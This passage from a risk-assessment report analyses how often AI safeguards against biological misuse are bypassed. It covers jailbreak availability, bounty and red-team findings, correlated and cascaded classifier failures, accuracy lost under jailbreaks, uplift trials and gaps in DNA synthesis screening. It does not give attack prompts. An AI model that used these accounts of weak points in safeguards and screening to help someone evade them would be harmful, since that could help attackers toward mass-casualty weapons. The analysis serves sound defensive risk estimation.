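Availability is the better guide when an attacker needs help continuously, for example to solve problems as they come up in a laboratory. The chance of an opening is the better guide when one session is enough, as it might be for someone who wants a complete plan or a single piece of attack code. A developer can improve one of these figures without improving the other:

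| Days between failures | Days to notice | Days to fix | Availability | Chance of an opening in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 10 | 14% | 95% |
| 60 | 0 | 2 | 3% | 95% |
| 60 | 20 | 10 | 33% | 95% |
| 240 | 0 | 10 | 4% | 53% |

Fixing bypasses faster reduces the share of time that one is available, but not the chance that one appears during the deployment. Making bypasses harder to find reduces both. Faster fixes can still help against an attacker who checks only once a week, since that attacker could easily miss a bypass that works for two days.

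Many projects fall between these extremes. Suppose a six-month project needs the model's help at three widely separated points. The chance that a bypass is open on all three days is only 0.3%, but the attacker can pause and wait. Each wait averages 51 days, so the project takes about eleven months instead of six. The delay could still prevent some attacks, because people give up. Righetti estimates that the share of attackers still going halves each time the duration doubles. At that rate, a little under half of those who last six months would quit before reaching eleven months.

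Days when a bypass is available also come in blocks, which makes a short project less likely to include one. If bypasses are available on 10% of days and those days are scattered at random, a 60-day project will almost certainly include at least one. If they instead come in ten-day blocks about 90 days apart, the chance is close to 50%.

The time to notice is usually the hardest of these quantities to measure, since an attacker has no reason to report a bypass. It can also be far longer than the time to fix. According to The Next Web, contractors who had improperly obtained a key to Anthropic's models could use it for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Some failures are easier to catch. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to its models on its own platform and on Amazon's and Google's to check that its classifier guards block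 the same content on each. These tests can reveal a guard that has stopped working, but not a jailbreak that is missing from the test set.

In May 2025 Anthropic planned to run slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations, partly to spot jailbreaks in use and measure how often people discovered them. By February 2026 it had lowered the priority of this work because the results weren't actionable enough. Its evidence about the discovery rate now comes mainly from people rewarded for reporting jailbreaks, outside red teams and web searches. All three can miss a jailbreak that an attacker keeps private.

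### Anthropic's "1 day out of 5–10"

In 2025, Anthropic estimated that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its protected models would be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. It counted a jailbreak as highly effective if it produced detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous domain, and as publicly known if anyone could readily find it by searching the internet for a word like "jailbreak". Anthropic expected the risk to be lower than the share of days suggests, because jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. If such jailbreaks turned out to be available far more often, Anthropic thought it would very likely notice and could then consider more burdensome measures.

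The record by February 2026 was better than the estimate in one respect, because Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak since it launched its upgraded classifier guards in May 2025. The companies it pays to search hidden parts of the web had found none there either, though Anthropic could not tell whether none existed or the companies had failed to get into the right places.

Nine months without a public jailbreak is only moderate evidence that the safeguards are reliable, and how strong it is depends on how long each jailbreak would have lasted. If jailbreaks are available for a fixed share of the time, longer-lasting ones must be rarer, so a long gap between them is less surprising. The next table gives the chance of nine months without a public jailbreak under different assumptions, starting from a day when the safeguards hold.

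| If each jailbreak stays open for | True availability 10% | True availability 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5% | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 37% | 11% |

If each opening lasted ten days, the clean record would be good evidence that availability was below 20%, and some evidence that it was below 10%. If each lasted a month, the record would be almost no evidence against an availability of 10%. The time to fix a jailbreak therefore matters for interpreting the record as well as for predicting availability. Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside red teams had found privately. It had fixed all but the most recent, but did not say how many days the fixes took.

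The estimate also covers only public jailbreaks. Anthropic considers it less likely that an attacker would find a universal jailbreak alone or buy one. A buyer would have to find a seller whose other customers also kept the method from Anthropic, and the purchase could attract attention. Someone who finds a jailbreak also has a reason to report it, because Anthropic's bounty programme pays up to $45,000. On average, more than 100 people a month have taken part in the programme, testing the safeguards with eight harmful biological questions. Some have found jailbreaks, which shows that skilled outsiders can get past the safeguards. The reward may not tempt someone who wants to cause mass deaths, and a jailbreak that such a person finds would keep working until somebody else reports the same weakness or Anthropic happens to fix it.

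Anthropic said in February that it would revisit fix times in its next Risk Report, which it published on 14 August 2026. Neither the article in The Next Web nor the long review by thezvi mentions a new estimate of availability or fix times. According to the review, AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. If one skilled team can find weaknesses that more than 100 bounty hunters miss, a bounty programme that turns up few weaknesses is weak evidence that few remain.

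Counting open days also requires agreement on what qualifies as a bypass, as a dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that Anthropic released this restricted version of its Mythos model in June 2026. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem or take the model offline, so the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic then cut off all public access.

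Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the problem in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, saying the evidence pointed to a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that other public models could discover them without a bypass. None of these days would be included in a count of universal jailbreaks, though all of them might be if the count covered every answer the safeguards should have blocked.

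### How long it takes to find a bypass

Testers can measure the discovery rate before release by recording how long they search. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports such a test of a newer version of Anthropic's classifier guards. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak that consistently produced highly detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new system was the most robust that the researchers evaluated, measured both by how often testers found vulnerabilities and by the shortest time anyone took to find one.

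When people share bypasses, the shortest time anyone takes to find one matters most, because everyone else can then use it. For an attacker who has to search alone, the typical time for someone of similar skill is more relevant.

Even if 1,700 hours of testing turn up no universal jailbreak, people may still find one after release. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of at most one universal jailbreak per 570 hours or so of searching. If 100 people each searched for ten hours a month, that upper bound would mean a new one about every 17 days. The calculation assumes that everyone's hours are equally productive. A few exceptional testers may account for most discoveries, in which case the total number of hours is weak evidence unless those people took part.

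Results also differ widely between models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research by one of its authors that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. It adds that people have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models, most recently OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No single trend therefore applies to all developers. One company's safeguards may take longer to defeat with each version while another's remain easy to bypass, and an attacker can choose between them.

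Hundreds of working bypasses also undermine the simple formula, which assumes that one fix restores the safeguards. If a developer blocks one bypass, availability stays at 100% for anyone who knows another. The time to fix should then be the time until no effective bypass remains, which could be much longer than the time needed to block the latest one reported.

### Why the rate changes

AISI expects new methods to appear during deployment and more people to try them. This can greatly increase availability. If ten times as many people searched in the earlier example, and discoveries rose in proportion, a new jailbreak would appear every six days. With ten-day fixes, the simple formula gives an availability of 63%. Availability would be about 81% if people kept finding new jailbreaks while the developer was fixing the last one.

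Automation can have the same effect without adding people. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested Anthropic's safeguards over an extended period. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how they found universal jailbreaks tailored to the company's defences and built systems that automated part of the search. Attackers could automate their searches too, although outsiders know less about the defences and risk a ban with each attempt.

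A jailbreak that one person keeps secret raises b for that person alone, while one posted on a popular website raises it for everyone until the developer fixes it. The developer is also more likely to notice a public jailbreak, so it may help many people briefly, while a private one may help a few people for months. Whether a jailbreak stays private depends partly on money. Anthropic watches for signs that universal jailbreaks sell for more than its bounty pays, since people might then sell their discoveries instead of reporting them.

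Fixing known jailbreaks can make new ones harder to find. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes testers who worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find, report and fix attacks. Anthropic found that many of the universal jailbreaks reported to it used overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one jailbreak might also block others that nobody has reported. If the number of weaknesses is limited, discoveries should become rarer as the developer fixes them.

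Updates can reverse this progress, because a new model or a cheaper classifier may have weaknesses that the old one lacked. Anthropic has changed its guards repeatedly to make them more robust and to cut costs, and it generally runs a dedicated bounty to test the new system before a significant change. The weeks after a release are still likely to be riskier than the average over the model's lifetime, because many people start searching for weaknesses at once and the developer has had little time to learn from them.

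To track these changes, AISI suggests monitoring risk through continuous testing or a bounty programme, so that the developer can strengthen its safeguards or restrict the model if the results worsen. Safeguards may fail suddenly, a case that Clymer and colleagues include in their simulations.

### Layers that fail together

Developers use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* that its defences are each imperfect but together make the model very difficult to misuse. The difficulty of misuse depends on whether the defences fail at the same time.

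Suppose an attacker has to get past two safeguards, and each has a working bypass on one day in seven. If the failures are independent, the attacker can get past both on one day in 49, or about a week a year. If every bypass works on both safeguards, the attacker can get past both on one day in seven, or 52 days a year.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for cases in between. If two safeguards fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures,

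chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation is 0 if the two safeguards fail independently, and it can reach 1 only if they always fail together. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 means that both are failing 8% of the time, or about 30 days a year, which is four times the figure for independent safeguards. Adding the second safeguard still reduces the days with no working safeguard from 52 to about 30, but this is a much smaller reduction than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

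Failures of different safeguards are likely to be somewhat correlated. Safeguards around the same model may all be weak on the same kinds of request, and two classifiers trained on similar examples may miss similar things. Attackers also search for a method that defeats every layer, so the failures are not independent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmful requests, mainly with Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They compared the results of using the safeguards together with an estimate based on tests of each one alone. In every comparison precise enough to show which was higher, the combined safeguards let through more harmful requests than estimated. They also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an estimated 60%.

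Much of the correlation in the experiment came from differences between the requests. Some were easier than others to get answered even without safeguards, and this accounted for 71% of the association between pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard classifier. The experiment could not show that any pair shared a weakness beyond this.

The guard classifier provided most of the protection. In the first series of automated attacks, it cut the success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. A second type of attack succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier with a thirtieth of the search budget. These percentages probably don't carry over to today's commercial systems, which use larger models and purpose-built guards. But the experiment shows why a developer should attack the complete system in more than one way before claiming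 that its layers compensate for one another's weaknesses.

Two classifiers can also form a single layer. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system that saves computing power by having a lightweight check screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The second classifier can't catch dangerous exchanges that the first doesn't pass on. If the first misses 5% of dangerous exchanges and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the pair misses 14.5%. Multiplying the two rates would give 0.5%, which is 29 times too low, because it assumes that both classifiers screen every exchange and that either can block it.

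## How much a bypassed model helps an attacker

An attacker who gets past the safeguards gains only as much as the model's answers are worth. The basic formula sets that gain at p₁ − p₀, the full uplift from a helpful-only model, but many bypasses make the answers worse. If s is the share of the uplift that survives a bypass, the model adds this much to yearly expected harm:

N × D × b × s × (p₁ − p₀)

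In one version of the invented case, a bypass gives attackers a 0.3% chance of success instead of 0.5%, so s is one half. Researchers study p₁ − p₀ in uplift trials, and s in separate experiments that test a model's accuracy with and without a bypass.

### Uplift in written plans

In the two-day planning trial described earlier, people who had the helpful-only Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic's system card gives the ratio as 2.53. The Claude group also made fewer critical errors, those serious enough to make a plan fail, but every participant made some. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic recruited only eight to ten contractors per group through two outside firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In groups that small, one or two unusually able people can shift the average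 noticeably. The institute compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

A score of 63% doesn't mean a 63% chance of success. If one uncorrected error is enough to stop an attack, the plans in both groups might fail every time, and we couldn't estimate p₁ or p₀ from the ratio of scores. If attackers can find and fix their errors as they go, a plan with fewer errors could raise the chance of success by a factor of more than 2.53. Experts also probed the model separately. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that these experts saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

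More capable models seem to give attackers more help with planning. Anthropic notes that a 2023 experiment with a similar design found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with a language model and plans they wrote with the internet alone. *RSP Evaluations*, Anthropic's summary of its tests of Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports that people using it for a virology plan averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. None of the Mythos Preview users produced a complete protocol. In another trial, on catastrophic scenarios, graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed.

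The same summary gives 5.6 failures for Claude Opus 4.5, fewer than for the newer Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may be worse at this task, but a gap of one failure may also reflect who happened to take part, so it would be unwise to infer a precise trend from these numbers.

### Uplift in the laboratory

Testing people's plans is much cheaper than testing their laboratory work. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot showed no uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, so Claude had little room to improve their results.

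Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a far larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off.

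| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The trial's main result was that AI gave no uplift on the core tasks, but this is weak evidence that there was none. With only nine successes, the data are compatible with AI access cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

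The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the experiment, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Other results also suggest modest help. The AI group finished cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of that group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

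In the invented case, full use of the model raises the chance of success fivefold. If the true figure were 1.42, the guarded model would add about 0.0008 successes a year instead of 0.008. At 2.62, the top of the interval, it would add about 0.003. These figures treat the whole project as a single task. Cubing 1.42 to cover three tasks would give 2.9, but the researchers' modeled ratio for the core sequence is only 1.32. Help with one task doesn't necessarily compound, because the person may still get stuck on the next.

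### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

A difference in models can't easily explain the gap, since Claude Opus 4 was available in both trials. But the trials measured different things. A plan gets partial credit for every sound step, while a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) with a mistake in it counts as a failure. The laboratory trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which are problems a plan has to address. A model could therefore give real help with planning but little with the work that follows.

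The time allowed may also matter. In two days, a person with only a search engine cannot read much, so a model that summarises the literature gives a large advantage. Over eight weeks, people using only a search engine can catch up. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues found that the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but chose the correct ones at about the same rate as the internet group.

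Novices also struggle to spot wrong answers. In the cloning task, the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials, and participants didn't know enough to notice. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group came to find the models less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

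Neither trial gives an upper limit on uplift. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case, because newer models and specialised biology tools make fewer of these errors and people are becoming better at using them. Four in ten people in the AI group, for example, never uploaded a photograph of their work, which the models could have examined. The trials also provide little evidence about skilled attackers, who can recognise a bad answer. Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons.

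### How much accuracy survives a bypass

These trials used models without some or all of their safeguards. An attacker who has to bypass safeguards may get worse answers, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. It is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

loss = (accuracy without a bypass − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without a bypass

Harmful answers are difficult to grade, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions to measure how much accuracy models lose when their safeguards are bypassed. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions with known answers, bypassed the refusals in eight ways and counted correct answers among the responses. Some bypasses barely reduced accuracy, while others reduced it by up to 92% in mathematics. In one test, a model that normally solved 94% of school-level problems would have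 been right only about 8% of the time after a bypass. The largest loss was 26% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose own safeguards they tested.

A bypass's success rate was a poor guide to the quality of the answers it produced, so a red team that counts any answer as a success can overstate the danger. Bypassing safeguards reduced answer quality about as much in larger versions of the open model Llama 3.1 as in smaller ones, which suggested that the loss might persist as models improved.

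Newer measurements contradict that. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 bypasses on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. For each bypass, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The strongest bypass reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. In a separate test with 25 harmful prompts, that bypass also got between 92% and 100% of exchanges past Anthropic's classifier.

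The two papers used different models, attacks and scoring rules, so they don't show exactly why the loss shrank. One likely reason is that many bypasses disguise the question, and stronger models interpret disguised questions better. Zhu and colleagues expect the loss to keep falling, though they tested only one company's models. Most of their 28 bypasses fail against current classifiers, so the average loss over all 28 matters less than the loss from the few that work.

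A small loss of accuracy can remove a larger share of the uplift, because uplift is only the improvement over the baseline. Suppose the planning scores for Claude Opus 4 fell by the same percentages as accuracy did in these tests. The baseline is the internet-only group's score of 25%, so full uplift is 38 points.

| Loss of accuracy | Planning score after a bypass | Share of uplift that survives (s) |
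|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62% | 97% |
| 7.7% | 58% | 87% |
| 33.1% | 42% | 45% |
| 60% | 25% | About zero |

It is uncertain whether the losses on multiple-choice questions carry over to plans. Bypasses tended to lower scores more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test of longer tasks, Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, searching the web and delegating parts of the work. It lost an average of 40% of its score across nine bypasses, compared with 8–15% on the question sets. But the researchers had adapted the bypasses only roughly to this kind of work, and an attacker who put in more effort might lose less of the model's performance.

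The percentage loss also doesn't show how capable the bypassed model still is. At maximum reasoning effort, a bypassed Opus 4.6 outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a bypass on all five sets of questions. A new model that has lost a quarter of its ability may therefore be more useful to an attacker than an old one at full ability. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the loss in a safety case unless they have tested the particular model, bypass and task.

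### A model of a project with many steps

Even a modest loss of detail could matter a great deal if a project has many steps and each must succeed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's classifier guards, illustrates this with a simple model. It assumes that a step succeeds 95% of the time if the attacker has as much detail as a helpful-only model would give, 50% of the time with half the detail, and 5% of the time with less.

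Their best red-teamer got full detail on about 60% of questions, and they assume half the detail on the other 40%. The chance of completing a step is then

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

For a project of n steps, the chance of success is 0.77ⁿ with the guarded model and 0.95ⁿ with the unguarded one.

| Steps | Unguarded model | Guarded model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2-fold |
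| 5 | 77% | 27% | 2.9-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8-fold |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |

The paper reports a larger reduction for 50 steps, about 100,000-fold, because it uses the median of simulated attackers. A few lucky attackers get full detail on most steps, which raises the average above the median. Expected harm depends on the average, so a 36,000-fold reduction is the better figure for a risk estimate.

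In some ways the assumptions favour the attacker. The 60% comes from the best of more than 100 red-teamers, who could improve their answers after feedback. The automatic grading was also generous. Some responses earned up to 8 points out of 12 by including the expected technical terms. That is close to the 9.2 a helpful-only model averaged, but reviewers found these responses would have been less useful to an attacker.

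Other assumptions make the safeguards look much stronger than they may be. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real steps differ in difficulty and depend on one another, and that people can recover from errors. Small changes to the ten-step case show how much this matters:

- **Retries.** Suppose the attacker can attempt each step three times, with the same information each time. A step with half the detail now succeeds 87.5% of the time, and the whole project succeeds 60% of the time, as often as an unguarded attacker who gets one try per step. An unguarded attacker with three tries almost always succeeds, so the safeguards reduce success by a factor of 1.7 instead of 8.
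- **Other sources.** If textbooks or another AI model supply the missing detail for half of the incomplete answers, the attacker has full detail on 80% of steps. The chance of success rises from 7% to 22%.
- **Unequal steps.** If seven of the steps are easy enough to succeed 95% of the time even with a partial answer, the safeguards affect only the other three. The project then succeeds 32% of the time.
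- **A universal jailbreak.** If 60% of attackers get full detail on every step and the rest get half the detail throughout, the average answer is as good as before, but 36% of projects succeed.

Retries help only if the attacker can tell that a step has failed. A mistake that shows up only at the end could waste months, and a novice may not know which step caused it. An attacker also has to suspect that an answer is wrong before looking elsewhere for a better one. Novices in the laboratory trial missed errors, which suggests that these corrections will often fail.

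The trial casts doubt on the 5% figure, however. More than half of the internet-only group completed cell culture, a task with several steps, although they had eight weeks and unlimited attempts. If people can do that well without AI, blocking an answer hinders them less than the simple model implies. The model's exponential decline is therefore a poor basis for a numerical estimate of risk, though it does show why dozens of good answers are harder to get than one.

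### If one session gives most of the help

The argument from many steps fails if an attacker can get most of the benefit at once, a possibility Anthropic acknowledged in its February report. In the simple model, this is close to the one-step case, where safeguards reduce the attacker's success rate only from 95% to 77%.

A patient attacker is also likely to get that one session. In the earlier example, the chance of an opening within 180 days was 95%. Suppose the session provides 80% of the uplift. Using the invented figures for attempts and success, the guarded model would then add

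10 × 95% × 80% × 0.4% = 0.030 successes a year

This is nearly four times the original 0.008. The safeguards would remove only a quarter of the 0.040 that the model would add without them.

Each pattern has some evidence behind it. The AI group in the laboratory trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, which suggests that novices want help throughout a project. But Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier users did better at cell culture, and the large gains in the planning trials took two days at most. A developer might reasonably count on interruptions to hinder someone who needs months of help in the laboratory, but it would need a different argument for someone who mainly needs a plan.

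## Barriers that lie outside the AI model

An attacker with a good plan still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work, pay for everything and avoid attention. AI developers control none of these obstacles, but an estimate of residual risk has to account for them because they affect whether help from a model leads to an attack.

Let q be the share of attackers who would get past an outside barrier, and suppose AI makes no difference to it. If the figures for p₀ and p₁ leave the barrier out, the model adds this much to yearly expected harm:

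N × D × b × s × q × (p₁ − p₀)

In the invented case, attackers get the model's full help once they bypass its safeguards. A barrier that stops half of them cuts the model's contribution from 0.008 successes a year to 0.004. Because the barrier also stops people who don't use AI, it halves the baseline from 0.010 to 0.005.

Some barriers affect other terms as well:

| Barrier | Terms it changes | Why |
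|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | p₀, p₁ and N | It blocks orders and may put people off trying |
| Controls on materials and equipment | p₀ and p₁ | Some attackers can't get what they need |
| Hands-on skill | p₀ and p₁, by different amounts | AI may supply part of the skill |
| Money | N, p₀ and p₁ | Some people never start and others run out |
| Secrecy and policing | N, p₀ and p₁ | Fear of arrest deters some people, and police stop others |
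| Vaccines and hospital capacity | D | They reduce deaths after an attack |

### What synthesis screening checks

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, argues that almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires such DNA. The staff and their research partners assessed more than 200 other possible control points, and none looked as promising.

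DNA providers screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, DNA company executive Jason Gammack explains that a match leads the provider to investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Checking customers costs more than checking sequences. IFP cites a study that found a customer check costs $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance.

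IFP counts roughly 200 providers of gene-length DNA worldwide, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Leading companies have screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade, but IFP thinks too few companies do. It wants more than 80% of providers to screen by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Even if every provider in China, the United States and the EU screened, that would be only 69% of providers, so about a third of those elsewhere would also have to screen to reach 80%. These are shares of companies, and the share of orders screened could be higher or lower.

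Tests of DNA synthesis screening have been discouraging. A 2025 study suggested that many providers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Its method was controversial, but according to IFP, several unpublished studies support the general conclusion, and some companies that claim to screen do it poorly. Another study found that AI protein-design tools from about 2023 could produce versions of dangerous sequences that screening software missed, though developers have since patched the software. In laboratory tests, a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function, so sequences that evade screening may not work.

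A simple calculation shows how coverage and accuracy combine. If a share c of providers screen, those providers catch a share e of dangerous orders, and the attacker can't tell which providers screen, then

chance that one order gets through = 1 − c × e

With 80% coverage and 90% accuracy, an attacker's order has a 28% chance of getting through. An attacker who can keep trying without consequences will eventually succeed. If half of those refused are arrested or give up after each refusal, 44% of attackers still succeed, or 84% at 30% coverage. A provider that turns down an order without reporting it therefore loses much of the benefit of refusing.

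IFP's own model also assumes the attacker can identify a provider that doesn't screen. Under that assumption, patchy screening coverage provides almost no benefit, and the benefit rises quickly only once coverage exceeds 50–60%. IFP therefore wants attackers to stay uncertain about which providers screen.

### Who has to screen

The United States has the most detailed rules, but they don't cover everyone. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy to replace a 2024 framework. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) through a service verified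 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Institutions that violate the policy can lose their federal funding.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, but neither had become law when NTI published its analysis on 12 November. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also raised the concern that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, so those already in use remain open to misuse (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

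The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they screened. Under the new policy, NIST will test screening services and suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. The list may encourage companies to join, but IFP had warned in June that naming the companies that screen also shows attackers which ones might not.

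In 2026, the European Union and the United Kingdom had plans for mandatory screening, but as of June IFP knew of no mandate in effect anywhere. The EU's proposed Biotech Act includes screening as a core security provision, and the UK government has named mandatory screening a priority. In August, Hopkins (2026) suggested in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread through trade, since foreign companies want access to the US market. IFP had spoken to a German provider that adopted a better screening tool so that its customers would qualify for US research grants.

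An estimate for a model on sale in late 2026 should therefore use the coverage that exists now. The new policy could justify a lower risk estimate later if tests show that it works.

### Materials, money and police

Screening makes sense for DNA because a sequence reveals something about what the buyer intends, while an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing. Ordinary laboratory supplies are also often easy to replace. IFP considers live pathogens about as important to control as synthetic DNA, because someone who has a sample doesn't need to build a virus from scratch.

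Money is a weaker barrier than it once was. Scientists spent $300,000 making the poliovirus genome in 2002, and IFP estimates that the equivalent DNA now costs less than $1,000. An attacker must still pay for equipment, laboratory space and months of living expenses, so the total cost has fallen by much less than the price of DNA.

It is hard to quantify how much policing reduces misuse risk. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes the American record of intercepting dangerous biological material as "defined more by luck than by design". Border agents lack standard procedures for identifying suspicious samples, and authorities have found unlicensed laboratories by accident.

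The chance of arrest also depends on how long a project takes. Suppose police have a 3% chance of discovering it in any month. They would discover 31% of year-long projects but only 17% of six-month projects. A model that halves the time needed therefore helps an attacker avoid arrest, even if it never gives advice about secrecy. It may also replace an accomplice who could have revealed the project.

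### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that a reaction is ready for the next step. If most attackers lack it and text can't teach it, even an excellent model will raise their chance of success only slightly.

The virologist Michael Imperiale argues in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Experiments fail, and according to the article, nobody can learn to diagnose the failures from a textbook alone. The laboratory trial described earlier seems to support this view, since AI access gave novices no measurable advantage on the core tasks.

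In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for security. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they and their colleagues at the non-profit SecureBio argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. Unlike a textbook, a model can also answer questions as problems arise and examine photographs of an experiment.

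AI models do well on written tests of troubleshooting. On SecureBio's virology test, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Novices with AI help scored 28%, while the latest models on their own scored 55–61%, so the novices evidently got much less help from the models than was available. However, the test measures advice, and good advice doesn't give anyone the manual skill that lab work requires.

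Much of the disagreement depends on why novices in the laboratory trial failed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found frequent model errors, which suggested to them that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. They also found that 2026 models gave better advice. As models improve, uplift should grow much more slowly if the main obstacle was manual skill than if it was bad advice. Repeating the trial with current models would help show which obstacle mattered more.

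An attacker might pay a contract laboratory or an automated one to do work that he can't do himself. Outsourcing would weaken the skill barrier but create another, since the laboratory can check its customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) announced that Sentinel Bio would start a programme to secure such services. An estimate that assumes outsourcing replaces skill should also include the chance that the contractor refuses or calls the police.

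The evidence doesn't justify treating lack of skill as an absolute barrier, even for novices, and it gives little reason to assume that AI has removed that barrier. A range for how much the barrier reduces risk is easier to defend than a single figure, and the range should differ between novices and trained biologists.

### Counting the same barrier twice

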